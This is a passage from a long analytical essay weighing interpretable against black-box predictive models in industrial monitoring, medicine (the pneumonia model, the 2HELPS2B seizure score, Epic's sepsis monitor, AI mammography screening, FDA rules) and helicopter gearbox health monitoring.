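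Research on operators of automated equipment is more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, who found that making automation more transparent greatly improved operators' accuracy and also improved their speed and situation awareness. Transparency in this research can mean showing the raw data behind the advice or the system's confidence in it, and an operator can use either to check an alarm. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which is dangerous when the automation is wrong.

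Whether people get feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. When participants got explanations but never learned the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they also learned the right answer after each case, it did about 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range includes zero. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when an explanation means the output is reliable.

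Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes experiments that varied feedback and interpretability separately. Feedback did much more than interpretability to make people follow the AI, but that doesn't mean they got better at judging when to follow it.

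Operators learn more about the alarms they act on than the ones they dismiss. A maintenance engineer who acts on an alarm finds out whether the pump was faulty when the crew opens it, but if she dismisses the alarm, she learns nothing unless the pump later fails, perhaps on someone else's shift. A plant could correct this by inspecting a sample of dismissed alarms and telling her the results. This would probably improve her judgement more than a better chart of feature contributions would, and she would need the results to use the chart well anyway.

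### A break-even case

The interpretable model has to make up for any faults it fails to flag. The following case is invented. Of 100 real faults, a black box flags 95 and an interpretable model flags 92. Operators wrongly dismiss 10% of the black box's true alarms, so they act on 95 × 0.90, or 85.5 faults. If they dismiss a share d of the interpretable model's true alarms, they act on 92 × (1 − d). This is more than 85.5 only if

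d < 1 − 85.5/92, or about 7.1%.

The explanation therefore has to prevent nearly three in ten of the wrongful dismissals just to break even. How hard that is depends on how operators treat the black box:

| Black box's true alarms dismissed | Faults acted on with the black box | Interpretable model does better if operators dismiss less than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.1 | Impossible |
| 5% | 90.3 | 1.9% |
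| 10% | 85.5 | 7.1% |
| 20% | 76.0 | 17.4% |

If operators dismiss fewer than about 3.2% of the black box's true alarms, the interpretable model cannot match the black box, even if operators dismiss none of the interpretable model's true alarms. The case for the interpretable model is strongest where staff already distrust their current monitor.

The Siemens figures allow a rough estimate of how much explanations could reduce dismissals. Workers overruled 6.5% of the network's correct outputs when they saw only a score and 1.4% when they saw a heatmap. Most of those outputs concerned boards without defects, so these are not exactly the rates at which workers dismiss true alarms. At those rates, operators would act on 88.8 faults with the unexplained black box, 90.7 with an interpretable model whose alarms they dismissed at the heatmap rate, and 93.7 with the black box and a heatmap. The interpretable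 model would lead operators to act on more faults than the explained black box only if it reduced dismissals by more than a post hoc explanation would.

False alarms complicate the comparison. Operators could reach a dismissal rate of zero by acting on every alarm, but the crew would then open many healthy pumps. An explanation that makes operators more trusting in general pushes them toward acting on everything. The radiologists with heatmaps accepted about ten more of every 100 correct outputs and seven more of every 100 wrong ones. That is a good trade-off when most outputs are correct, but on the Cleveland wards only one sepsis alert in five was true. If nurses there responded to explanations as the radiologists did, then for every 100 alerts they would act on about two more true ones and between five and six more false ones. A hospital might accept nearly three needless checks for each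 extra case of sepsis it acts on. The two models may also differ in how many false alarms they raise, and fatigue from the extra alarms may cancel any benefit from explanation.

Differences in accuracy can also be much larger than three faults in 100. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which 121 people diagnosed patients remotely, using either advice from an AI model or a clinical prediction rule, which is a simple aid for judging how likely an illness is. They identified 10% of the infected patients with the rule and 60% to 62% with the AI. Showing the AI's performance figures, the contribution of each feature or similar past cases alongside its advice made little difference. This is one of the few comparisons between a simple tool and a more complex model, but it mainly shows that the rule missed most infections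 in this task. A more accurate simple model might have done much better.

Few plants could measure the break-even difference in dismissal rates. A trial would need about 1,400 true alarms from each monitor to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 7.1%. A factory with a dozen faults a year could instead replay recorded alarms with known outcomes to its operators, half with one display and half with the other, and count how many true and false alarms they act on. Replays leave out night shifts and phone calls, so operators would probably perform better with either display than they would on the job.

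### The expert who reads the model beforehand

In all these experiments, people judged single cases. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) distinguishes such users, who must decide whether to trust or override an output, from engineers who debug a system's failures and specialists who check its reasoning. Engineers or specialists who review a monitor before it goes into service can spend a week on it, vary one input at a time and consult colleagues. If they find a flaw, they can have it fixed for every later case, including faults that would otherwise have raised no alarm.

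Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed apartments that their model would misprice, and found them by reading its weights. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms. They note that the search would have been harder with a black box. But showing participants the same weights made them less likely to notice a mistake.

The experiments on users therefore do not show that readable models are no help in finding errors, and we cannot assume that reviewers succeed because they have more time. The evidence for reviewers consists mainly of individual cases, such as the power engineers in New York whose comments led Rudin's team to correct its data. None of the experiments described here gave some reviewers a readable model and others a black box and counted the flaws each group found. Such a trial would be fairly cheap, since researchers could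 plant the flaws themselves, as Jabbour's team did.

Reviewers and operators also need different displays. A reviewer needs every weight and curve, including those that rarely matter, but an operator has minutes to act and a pilot may have only seconds. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. In a bearing monitor, the alarm screen could show the feature that contributed most, a link to its spectrum and a warning if the reading is unlike any in the training data, with the full table of contributions one click away.

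## Medicine: checkable scores and the case for validation instead

Medicine has the best-known case of specialists reading a model and finding a dangerous flaw before anyone relied on it. There is also a well-developed argument in medicine that hospitals should instead ask for proof that a tool works, whether or not anyone can understand how. Both sides accept that errors can kill, but they disagree about whether an interpretable model is worth the possible loss of accuracy and extra labour.

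### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 86% on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

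The project also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the hospital wanted to know who could safely stay at home, and the data recorded what happened to asthma patients after intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home people who urgently needed hospital care.

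The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But the team rejected the networks because it could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and so look safer than they were. The project used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

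Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted an additive model with a curve for each feature and a coloured map for each of ten pairs. On 4,352 patients held back for testing, the results were:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.3% |
| Random forest | 84.6% |
| Boosting | 84.9% |
| Additive model, single features | 85.4% |
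| Additive model with pairs | 85.8% |

The test set had roughly 470 deaths, so differences this small could be chance, but they don't suggest that the readable model was less accurate. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about two points on this dataset, which would make them about as accurate as the additive model. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the additive model and boosting were practically tied at 78.3%.

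Expert-designed features performed worse than the readable curves an additive model learned from exact values. For the original project, doctors had divided each measurement into ranges they considered meaningful, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUROC fell by about one point.

### What reading the model made possible

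The additive model learned the asthma pattern again, this time as a separate graph that a doctor can delete or redraw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthma takes 0.5 off the score of a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, so the model gives a risk of 6%. Deleting the graph restores 10%, and redrawing it at +0.5 gives 15%.

The doctor cannot tell from the data which of those figures is right, because so few asthma patients went without intensive care, and has to decide from medical knowledge. The edit may lower the model's measured accuracy, since patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set. A hospital that compared the two versions by AUROC alone might therefore pick the dangerous one.

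In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and would investigate before editing the model. In the summary of a later AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the speaker adds that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain effect too. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based model had no rule about it. A readable model trained on the same data as a black box can therefore reveal some misleading patterns in that data, but it cannot show that the black box hasn't learned others.

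The heart rate graph exposed a different problem. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, meaning that it was normal or nobody had measured it, and contained no rates between 40 and 120. If a hospital had connected the model to a bedside monitor, most patients' heart rates would have been unlike any in the training data.

Whether a pattern is a flaw depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited pneumonia model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under usual care. It needs repair only if doctors will use it to decide on treatment.

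### A seizure score with six items

The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, which is a lot to review and far too many to use at a bedside. The seizure score 2HELPS2B is small enough to work out in one's head. After a brain injury, patients can have seizures without any visible movement. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect them, but continuous recording is expensive. The score helps a hospital decide how long to record each patient:

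| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent discharges on both | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| A past seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

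The estimated probability of a seizure is 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), so a score of 3 means 50%. Staff don't need the formula, because the card lists the risk for each score.

Specialists defined the patterns, but an algorithm chose among them and set the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, describe how it worked on 5,427 recordings with 87 input variables. It minimised

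(average prediction loss) + C · (number of features used),

where C is a small penalty, and allowed only whole-number points. The doctors required at most six features and fixed the direction of known risk factors, so that a past seizure, for example, could never lower the score.

Scorecards are usually made by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights, which can ruin the model. On one set of marketing data, rounding turned every weight into zero, so every customer got the same score. Across the test portions of that data, the average AUROC was 57.4% with rounding and 76.0% with a newer algorithm. The algorithm can also prove how close its scorecard is to the best one possible under the restrictions doctors set. If even the best scorecard performs poorly, the doctors know that their restrictions are the cause.

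Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the card on 2,111 new patients at five American centres and one in Brussels. The AUROC was 80.4%, compared with 81.9% in development. The predicted risks were close to the actual ones, though mostly a little low:

| Score | Predicted risk | Patients who had a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 4% |
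| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 93% |

These scores used the whole recording. The team then checked whether the first hour was enough, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure. Later seizures occurred in 3.1% of patients who scored 0, 12.0% of those who scored 1, and 26.6% of those who scored 2 or more. Struck and colleagues recommend recording for one hour if the score is 0, 12 hours if it is 1, and at least 24 hours if it is higher. A hospital that followed this schedule would miss a seizure in 3% to 4% of patients in each group.

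### One patient

For example, a patient has bleeding in the brain and had twitching in the right arm this morning. During the first hour of EEG, the neurologist sees repeating discharges on one side and no other features that the score counts. The discharges add one point and the twitching adds another. A total of 2 means a seizure risk of 27%, or about a third if this hospital resembles those in the validation study, so the patient stays on the EEG for at least 24 hours.

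A nurse then reports that the arm was only shivering. The neurologist removes one point, the risk drops to 12%, and 12 hours of recording is enough. Five hours later a brief burst of rhythmic discharges appears, which adds two points. The risk rises to 50%, and the recording goes back to at least 24 hours. Anyone who knows the findings can check each step.

The nurse can't check the underlying findings, because recognising the patterns takes long training. So the score is understandable to a neurologist but only partly to the staff who receive the total. Its accuracy also depends on how well the neurologist reads the trace, because any mistake there carries into the total.

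### What happened on the wards

Three hospital campuses in Texas added the score to their EEG reports in January 2025. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* that recording time for patients with scores of 0 to 2 fell by 22.5%. That figure matches the drop from December to February, the month with the shortest average. Across all such patients before and after the change, the average fell from 26.6 hours to 22.6, or about 15%. The study had no comparison group, so something other than the score may have contributed.

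Doctors only partly followed the score. Patients who scored 0 still spent an average of 16.4 hours on the EEG, although the card recommends one hour. Valaparla and colleagues note that many of the longest recordings were of patients with cardiac arrest, whose doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge the chance of recovery. Doctors can check a recommendation and still decide not to follow it, and some of these doctors may have had good reasons.

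The study is weak evidence that shorter recording is safe. No patient who scored 0 to 2 had a recorded seizure, but at the validation study's rates, about six of the 63 who scored 0 or 1 would be expected to have had one. The Texas patients may have been at lower risk, or some seizures may have happened after the recording stopped. Valaparla and colleagues also call a score of 2 low risk, while Struck and colleagues put it in the high-risk group.

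### Epic's sepsis monitor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis monitor, a logistic regression from 2018 whose details the company kept secret.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUROC was 63%, much worse than Epic had reported. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts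 Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports a later study in which the monitor did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Its features included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. As with the asthma patients, the data reflected what doctors did as well as how ill people were.

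Supporters of interpretable models can reasonably argue that a published list of weights would have led some pharmacist to question the weight on antibiotics within a week. Supporters of validation can answer that outside testing, rather than reading the model, exposed the monitor's flaws. Both are right, and the case counts mainly against secrecy, because a hospital can't benefit from a model's simple form if it isn't allowed to see it.

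In 2022 Epic replaced the monitor with boosted trees, which work better. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. The old version had an AUROC of 65% to 84% and the new one 82% to 92%. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were true, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. But Epic also addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let each hospital tune the monitor on its own records. Nobody has published a comparison with a logistic regression that had the same changes, so the trees may account for only part of the improvement.

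Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently during 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 85%, 89% or 94%, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. The hospitals had trained the model on the definition that gave 89%. Under that definition, the AUROC fell to 75% among patients admitted from the emergency department, the group in which doctors most need help. The overall figure was higher partly because two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis. The AUROC also fell to 75% when they kept only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected.

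Wong and colleagues report that 95 health care organisations used the new monitor in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools in general had lower and more variable AUROCs in use than the company had reported. Epic told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients.

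### Brain and heart signals without expert features

2HELPS2B depends on patterns that neurologists have named, but a deep network can take the EEG itself as input and might find others. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati et al., 2025) compared classical methods with foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many recordings, on 11 diagnostic tasks, including epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. The foundation models did well on some tasks, but simpler models often did about as well, particularly when the test data came from a different clinical setting. The result for bearings was similar.

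Networks have a clearer advantage on heart signals. In *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI*, Poterucha and colleagues (2025) trained a network called EchoNext on more than a million electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each ECG was paired with an ultrasound scan of the same patient's heart. On 3,200 ECGs, the network was right 77% of the time about whether the patient had structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve, while thirteen cardiologists reading the ECGs were right 64% of the time. This comparison did not include a model built on features chosen by cardiologists, but it suggests that ECGs contain information cardiologists do not know how to use, and a short list of features they chose would probably leave much of it out.

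A doctor cannot check how EchoNext reached its answer, but she can order an ultrasound, which is harmless and shows the valve directly. A false alarm then leads to one unnecessary scan. Interpretability matters less when a cheap, safe test can confirm the alarm than it does for the pneumonia patient sent home, because doctors discover a wrong answer there only when the patient gets worse.

### The argument for proof instead of explanation

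The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam added a second line of attack in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Together their argument runs:

1. Doctors already rely on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.
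2. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so an explanation that fits them proves little.
3. Careful testing can show directly whether a tool works.
4. Explanations of a black box's individual outputs are too unreliable to replace testing.
5. Hospitals should therefore require proven performance at a defined task, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation.

London's examples of unexplained treatments are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium, whose effect on mood is still not fully understood. The comparison is fair to complex models but not to secret ones, because pharmacists at least know what is in a lithium tablet. Hospitals using Epic's sepsis monitor did not have equivalent information about what was in the model.

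His distrust of theory applies to the pneumonia model. Doctors who delete a graph because it surprises them are trusting their own understanding over the data. They had good grounds to do so with asthma, since they knew where those patients had gone, but they have only a suspicion about chest pain. If a history of chest pain did protect patients, deleting its graph would make the model worse while making the doctors feel safer. The sensible response to a surprising graph is to look up how those patients were treated, though a hospital may not have the time.

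Ghassemi and colleagues share Rudin's objection to heatmaps, and add that doctors are likely to fill gaps in the explanation with their own assumptions. The trial in which heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model supports this objection. Rudin would replace the black box, but Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating it rigorously and warn against requiring explanations. Their objection to heatmaps doesn't apply to 2HELPS2B, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

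Accuracy is the remaining consideration. In the 1990s, a hospital that chose logistic regression over the neural network gave up nine points of AUROC on the first pneumonia dataset. London's conclusion is strong in that case, because many more patients would get the wrong decision. With the additive model of 2015, a hospital would apparently lose no accuracy, so it would need some other reason to prefer the black box.

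### A black box tested in a randomised trial

Breast-cancer screening in Sweden shows what validation can achieve. About 106,000 women took part in a trial that assigned them at random to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each one. In the other, an AI system scored every mammogram, sent most of them to a single radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for the readers. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

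| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

The gain in cancers found is large, but it doesn't measure lives saved. The women were assigned to groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in one and 355 in the other. Many of the extra cancers must have been ones that would not have become apparent before the next screening. Finding them early may save some women and give others treatment they never needed. Cancers that appeared between screenings are a better sign of harmful misses. These fell by 12%, a difference that could be due to chance.

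Even so, few interpretable models in medicine have evidence this good. The trial tested the system as radiologists used it, on the patients it was meant for, so the results already reflect how radiologists respond to its output. The trial did not include an interpretable model, so it does not show that a black box beats one. Mammograms are also images, and Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate there. A hospital can use a network to read mammograms and a six-item card to decide which patients stay on EEG monitoring without contradicting itself.

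### What validation can miss

Ordinary validation would not have caught the model's rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, because the asthma patients in the test set had also gone to intensive care. Testing the model at a second hospital that treated asthma patients the same way would have seemed to confirm the rule. A randomised trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the mistake, but only by putting asthma patients at risk. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get better data. Reading a model's rules is most valuable when the data reflect past treatment, as most hospital data do.

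A model's inputs also vary between hospitals and over time, unlike the drug in an aspirin tablet, because they depend on who the patients are, which tests doctors order and how clerks record the data. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Good results at one hospital are therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform at another, or at the same hospital in five years.

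Interpretable models drift as well. 2HELPS2B underestimated the risk at its new hospitals, and staff could correct most of the error by replacing the 3 in its formula with about 2.7. Engineers can recalibrate a black box's output in much the same way without examining how it works. An interpretable model has the advantage when the meaning of one feature changes, for example when a hospital starts giving antibiotics to every patient before surgery, because a reviewer can see which term is affected. With a black box, the hospital has to wait for the error rate to rise, which can take months if the outcome is rare.

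Testing is weakest for rare conditions. In the pneumonia test set of 4,352 patients, a condition that affects one patient in 500 would appear about nine times, and at the average death rate only one of those patients would die. One death is too few to show whether the model is safe for such patients. If the condition is a feature of an additive model, a specialist can at least see whether it raises or lowers the estimated risk. Because that estimate also rests on few cases, she can judge whether it is plausible but cannot confirm it. If the condition is not a feature, neither kind of model estimates its effect.

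Finally, doctors know things that are not in the database, a problem Rudin raised with COMPAS. Heavy sedation can change an EEG, and Valaparla and colleagues are unsure whether 2HELPS2B holds for heavily sedated patients. A neurologist who has seen the six items on the card knows that sedation is not among them and can keep such a patient on the EEG for longer, though she can't work out from the card how much longer. With a black box, she couldn't see whether sedation was already included, so she might count it twice or not at all.

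### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require medical AI to be interpretable. But under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain programs that advise doctors do not count as medical devices and so need no FDA review. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images or signals such as an EEG trace cannot qualify, even if they are interpretable.

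The agency's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the FDA applies this test. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's logic, the data behind it and how they validated it. It also considers urgency, because a doctor with minutes to act may not have time to review this information. The 2022 edition gave an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of software that the FDA regulates as a device.

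For AI that does count as a device, the FDA mainly demands evidence that it is safe and effective for its intended use. In transparency principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, the FDA asks developers to tell users what a device is for, how well it performs, what its limits are and, where possible, how it reaches its results. The words "where possible" allow black boxes, whereas the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. An American company can therefore sell a network that nobody can interpret if it satisfies the FDA with evidence of how the network performs.

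## Aviation: helicopter gearboxes and what regulators ask for

A helicopter has no spare main rotor gearbox. If the gearbox breaks up in flight, the rotor can come off and kill everyone on board. If the danger of serious errors justifies accepting the drawbacks of an interpretable model, helicopter operators should be among the first to use one. They have relied on expert-designed features for more than thirty years, but their regulators have also supported adding a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

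### From vibration to an alert

Operators began fitting health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to North Sea helicopters in the early 1990s. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) believes these systems contributed significantly to a fall in accidents caused by mechanical failure. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes how one such system worked on the AS332L Super Pumas of Bristow Helicopters, and how GE Aviation tried to improve it:

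1. Eleven sensors pick up vibration from the gearboxes and the parts attached to them.
2. For each shaft, software cuts the signal into pieces one turn long and averages them. Vibration that is out of step with the shaft mostly cancels out.
3. The software computes condition indicators for each shaft and gear.
4. It compares the indicators with thresholds, which it sets from a limited number of readings.
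5. A computer on the ground shows any alerts to maintenance engineers. They may inspect the part, swap a sensor, replace the gearbox, or put it on "close monitoring", which means that the helicopter keeps flying while they watch the readings.

Each indicator has a physical meaning, so an engineer can follow every step from vibration to alert. Vibration that repeats once per turn suggests an unbalanced or loose shaft. A gear with 47 teeth meshes 47 times per turn, so vibration at 47 times the shaft speed shows how its teeth are meeting. Another indicator, similar to kurtosis, measures sharp impacts.

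If a gearbox is defective when mechanics install it, however, the software learns the alert threshold from that gearbox's abnormal readings and sets it too high. Engineers also usually reset the threshold after investigating an alert, so alerts can stop even though the reading remains abnormal.

### The crack that no threshold caught

In 2002, engineers removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma after a chip warning, triggered when a detector catches metal particles in the oil. They found a large crack in the bevel pinion, a cone-shaped gear that helps redirect the drive from the engines towards the upright rotor shaft. The warning was lucky, because such a crack does not normally shed metal, but in this case a secondary crack had released a fragment.

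The health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) had raised no alert. Several indicators had been drifting, but they often drift in healthy gearboxes too. When GE compared the cracked gearbox with more than 100 others, only one indicator looked unusual, and it had been high before the crack developed. Checking each indicator separately was easy to understand, but it missed a fault visible only when several indicators were considered together.

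### A model of normal vibration

GE could not train a classifier on past faults because there were too few confirmed ones. It modelled normal behaviour instead, so that any unusual combination of readings would raise an alert. Its main models combined eight indicators and described how common each combination was:

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x).

Here x is the list of eight readings, and each N is a normal distribution with its own centre and spread. The weights w add up to 1. The model's output, which GE calls the fitness score, falls as the combination of readings becomes less typical.

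A hypothetical example with two indicators shows why combinations matter. Suppose that in healthy gearboxes both indicators have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A gearbox that reads 1.5 on both is unremarkable. If it reads 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other, the difference between them is 6.7 times its normal standard deviation, but separate thresholds would miss this because neither value is unusual by itself.

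The training data contained unidentified faults, mostly in sensors and wiring. To stop the model from learning these as normal, GE gave it more clouds than it needed, then removed those that did not represent gearboxes in general. This removed 8% of the model's information, compared with the 1% or 2% GE would remove for most data. GE built separate models for unusual levels and unusual trends, and modelled the impact indicator separately so that the other indicators would not mask it. The first trial therefore had 136 models for 35 shafts and gears.

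When run on the old records of the cracked pinion, the trend model gave a clear warning about 40 flying hours before engineers removed the gearbox. GE knew about this crack from the start, and it was one of the main reasons for the project. The result shows that the indicators contained a warning of this crack, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would catch others.

For the second trial, GE converted the fitness score into a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the most extreme readings in data simulated from the model of normal behaviour. A value of 0.9 does not mean that the gearbox has a 90% chance of being damaged, because estimating that chance would require records of confirmed faults. A plant or airline therefore could not use this number to set a threshold based on the consequences of missed faults and false alarms.

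### What the maintenance engineers saw

GE's model is a black box even though all its inputs are expert-designed features, because nobody can picture overlapping clouds in eight dimensions. To explain alerts, GE added influence factors, which measure how much each indicator contributes to the abnormal score. The factors add up to 1 when the score reaches the alert threshold, and engineers can compare them directly. For the cracked pinion, the factors showed that several indicators were responding. This was very hard to see in the ordinary charts because each indicator had its own scale.

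In the second trial, the influence factors on the engineers' screens did not explain one alert. An input shaft stayed in alert for a long time, although none of its indicators was unusual for the fleet and no factor stood out. GE then looked at a more complicated type of factor that it did not show to operators, and found that the overall vibration was too strong for the level of vibration from the meshing teeth. The simpler factors could not reveal this relationship between two indicators because they treated each one separately. Selbæk and Hammer found the same limitation in explanations that add up single-feature curves.

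The display also had 24 charts of influence factors for the different models, which risked overloading users with information, a problem that has made people worse at pricing apartments. GE later demonstrated a summary that reduced the eight main factors to four plain descriptions, such as "shaft order" and "gear mesh".

### What two trials found

Bristow used the system alongside its existing HUMS for six months in 2006, and again for most of 2008 with improved models. GE described 15 example cases from each trial, including three from 2007 in the second set:

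| Outcome | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new model identified a fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems identified a fault | 4 | 9 |
| Only the existing HUMS identified a fault | 1 | 0 |
| Existing HUMS gave a false or early alert | 1 | 0 |
| New model gave a false or early alert | 1 | 1 |
| Cause unknown | 2 | 4 |

Five of the six faults that only the new model found in the first trial were in the monitoring equipment itself. One was in a data-processing unit, and the alerts continued on another helicopter when engineers moved the unit there. Finding such faults is valuable because a broken sensor can hide a real crack or lead mechanics to repair a healthy part. During the second trial, a short circuit in a sensor cable led to needless work on a tail rotor. GE thought engineers might have found the cause sooner if they had known what the resulting erratic readings looked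 like.

The existing HUMS did better than the new model on a tail rotor with damage to three bearings, raising an alert because once-per-revolution vibration was too high. The new model's score responded but did not reach the alert threshold, perhaps because one strong indicator counted for too little among eight, or because similar faults had contaminated the training data. GE then added a model for critical shafts that used only two indicators, and it clearly detected the fault. Engineers could correct the problem this way because they knew which indicator should react to that kind of damage.

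None of these figures is a true detection rate. GE chose the cases as illustrations, and counted a fault if Bristow decided that maintenance was necessary or if the readings returned to normal after the work. In both trials, Bristow could not obtain any report on what was wrong inside a gearbox it had rejected. One gearbox went back to the manufacturer after the new model had been in alert for a year while the existing HUMS gave no alert, but nobody told Bristow whether it was damaged. The CAA considers the lack of such feedback a serious obstacle to better monitoring. It would hinder interpretable models as much as black boxes.

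The alert rates are easier to compare:

| Alerts per 100 flying hours | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Existing HUMS | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| New model | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| New model with a stricter threshold | | 5.3 |

Raising the threshold for the probability of anomaly from 0.90 to 0.98 would have reduced the average from about four alerts a day across the fleet to fewer than two, and 14 of the 15 example cases would still have raised an alert. The comparison with the existing HUMS is less certain, because a new filter available in 2008 could remove some of the HUMS alerts before engineers saw them.

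Even a good model left analysts with a lot of work. In the second trial, GE's analysts checked the results and sent Bristow a daily report, partly because some operators lack the staff or skills to examine another system. The CAA had already found that experienced analysts could usually see a defect in the data before any reading crossed a threshold, but could not examine all of a fleet's data.

The CAA recommended this type of monitoring for as many of the UK's offshore helicopter fleets as possible and commissioned a follow-up study, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (CAA, 2012). Its decision is evidence against using only interpretable models for the gravest risks. But the CAA did not have to choose between the two kinds of model, because the new one used the existing HUMS output without changing it. Engineers kept their old alerts and could look at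 the indicators behind a new one. Neither trial included a neural network working on the raw vibration or an additive model of the same indicators, which might also have caught the cracked pinion.

### Damage that the features do not reveal

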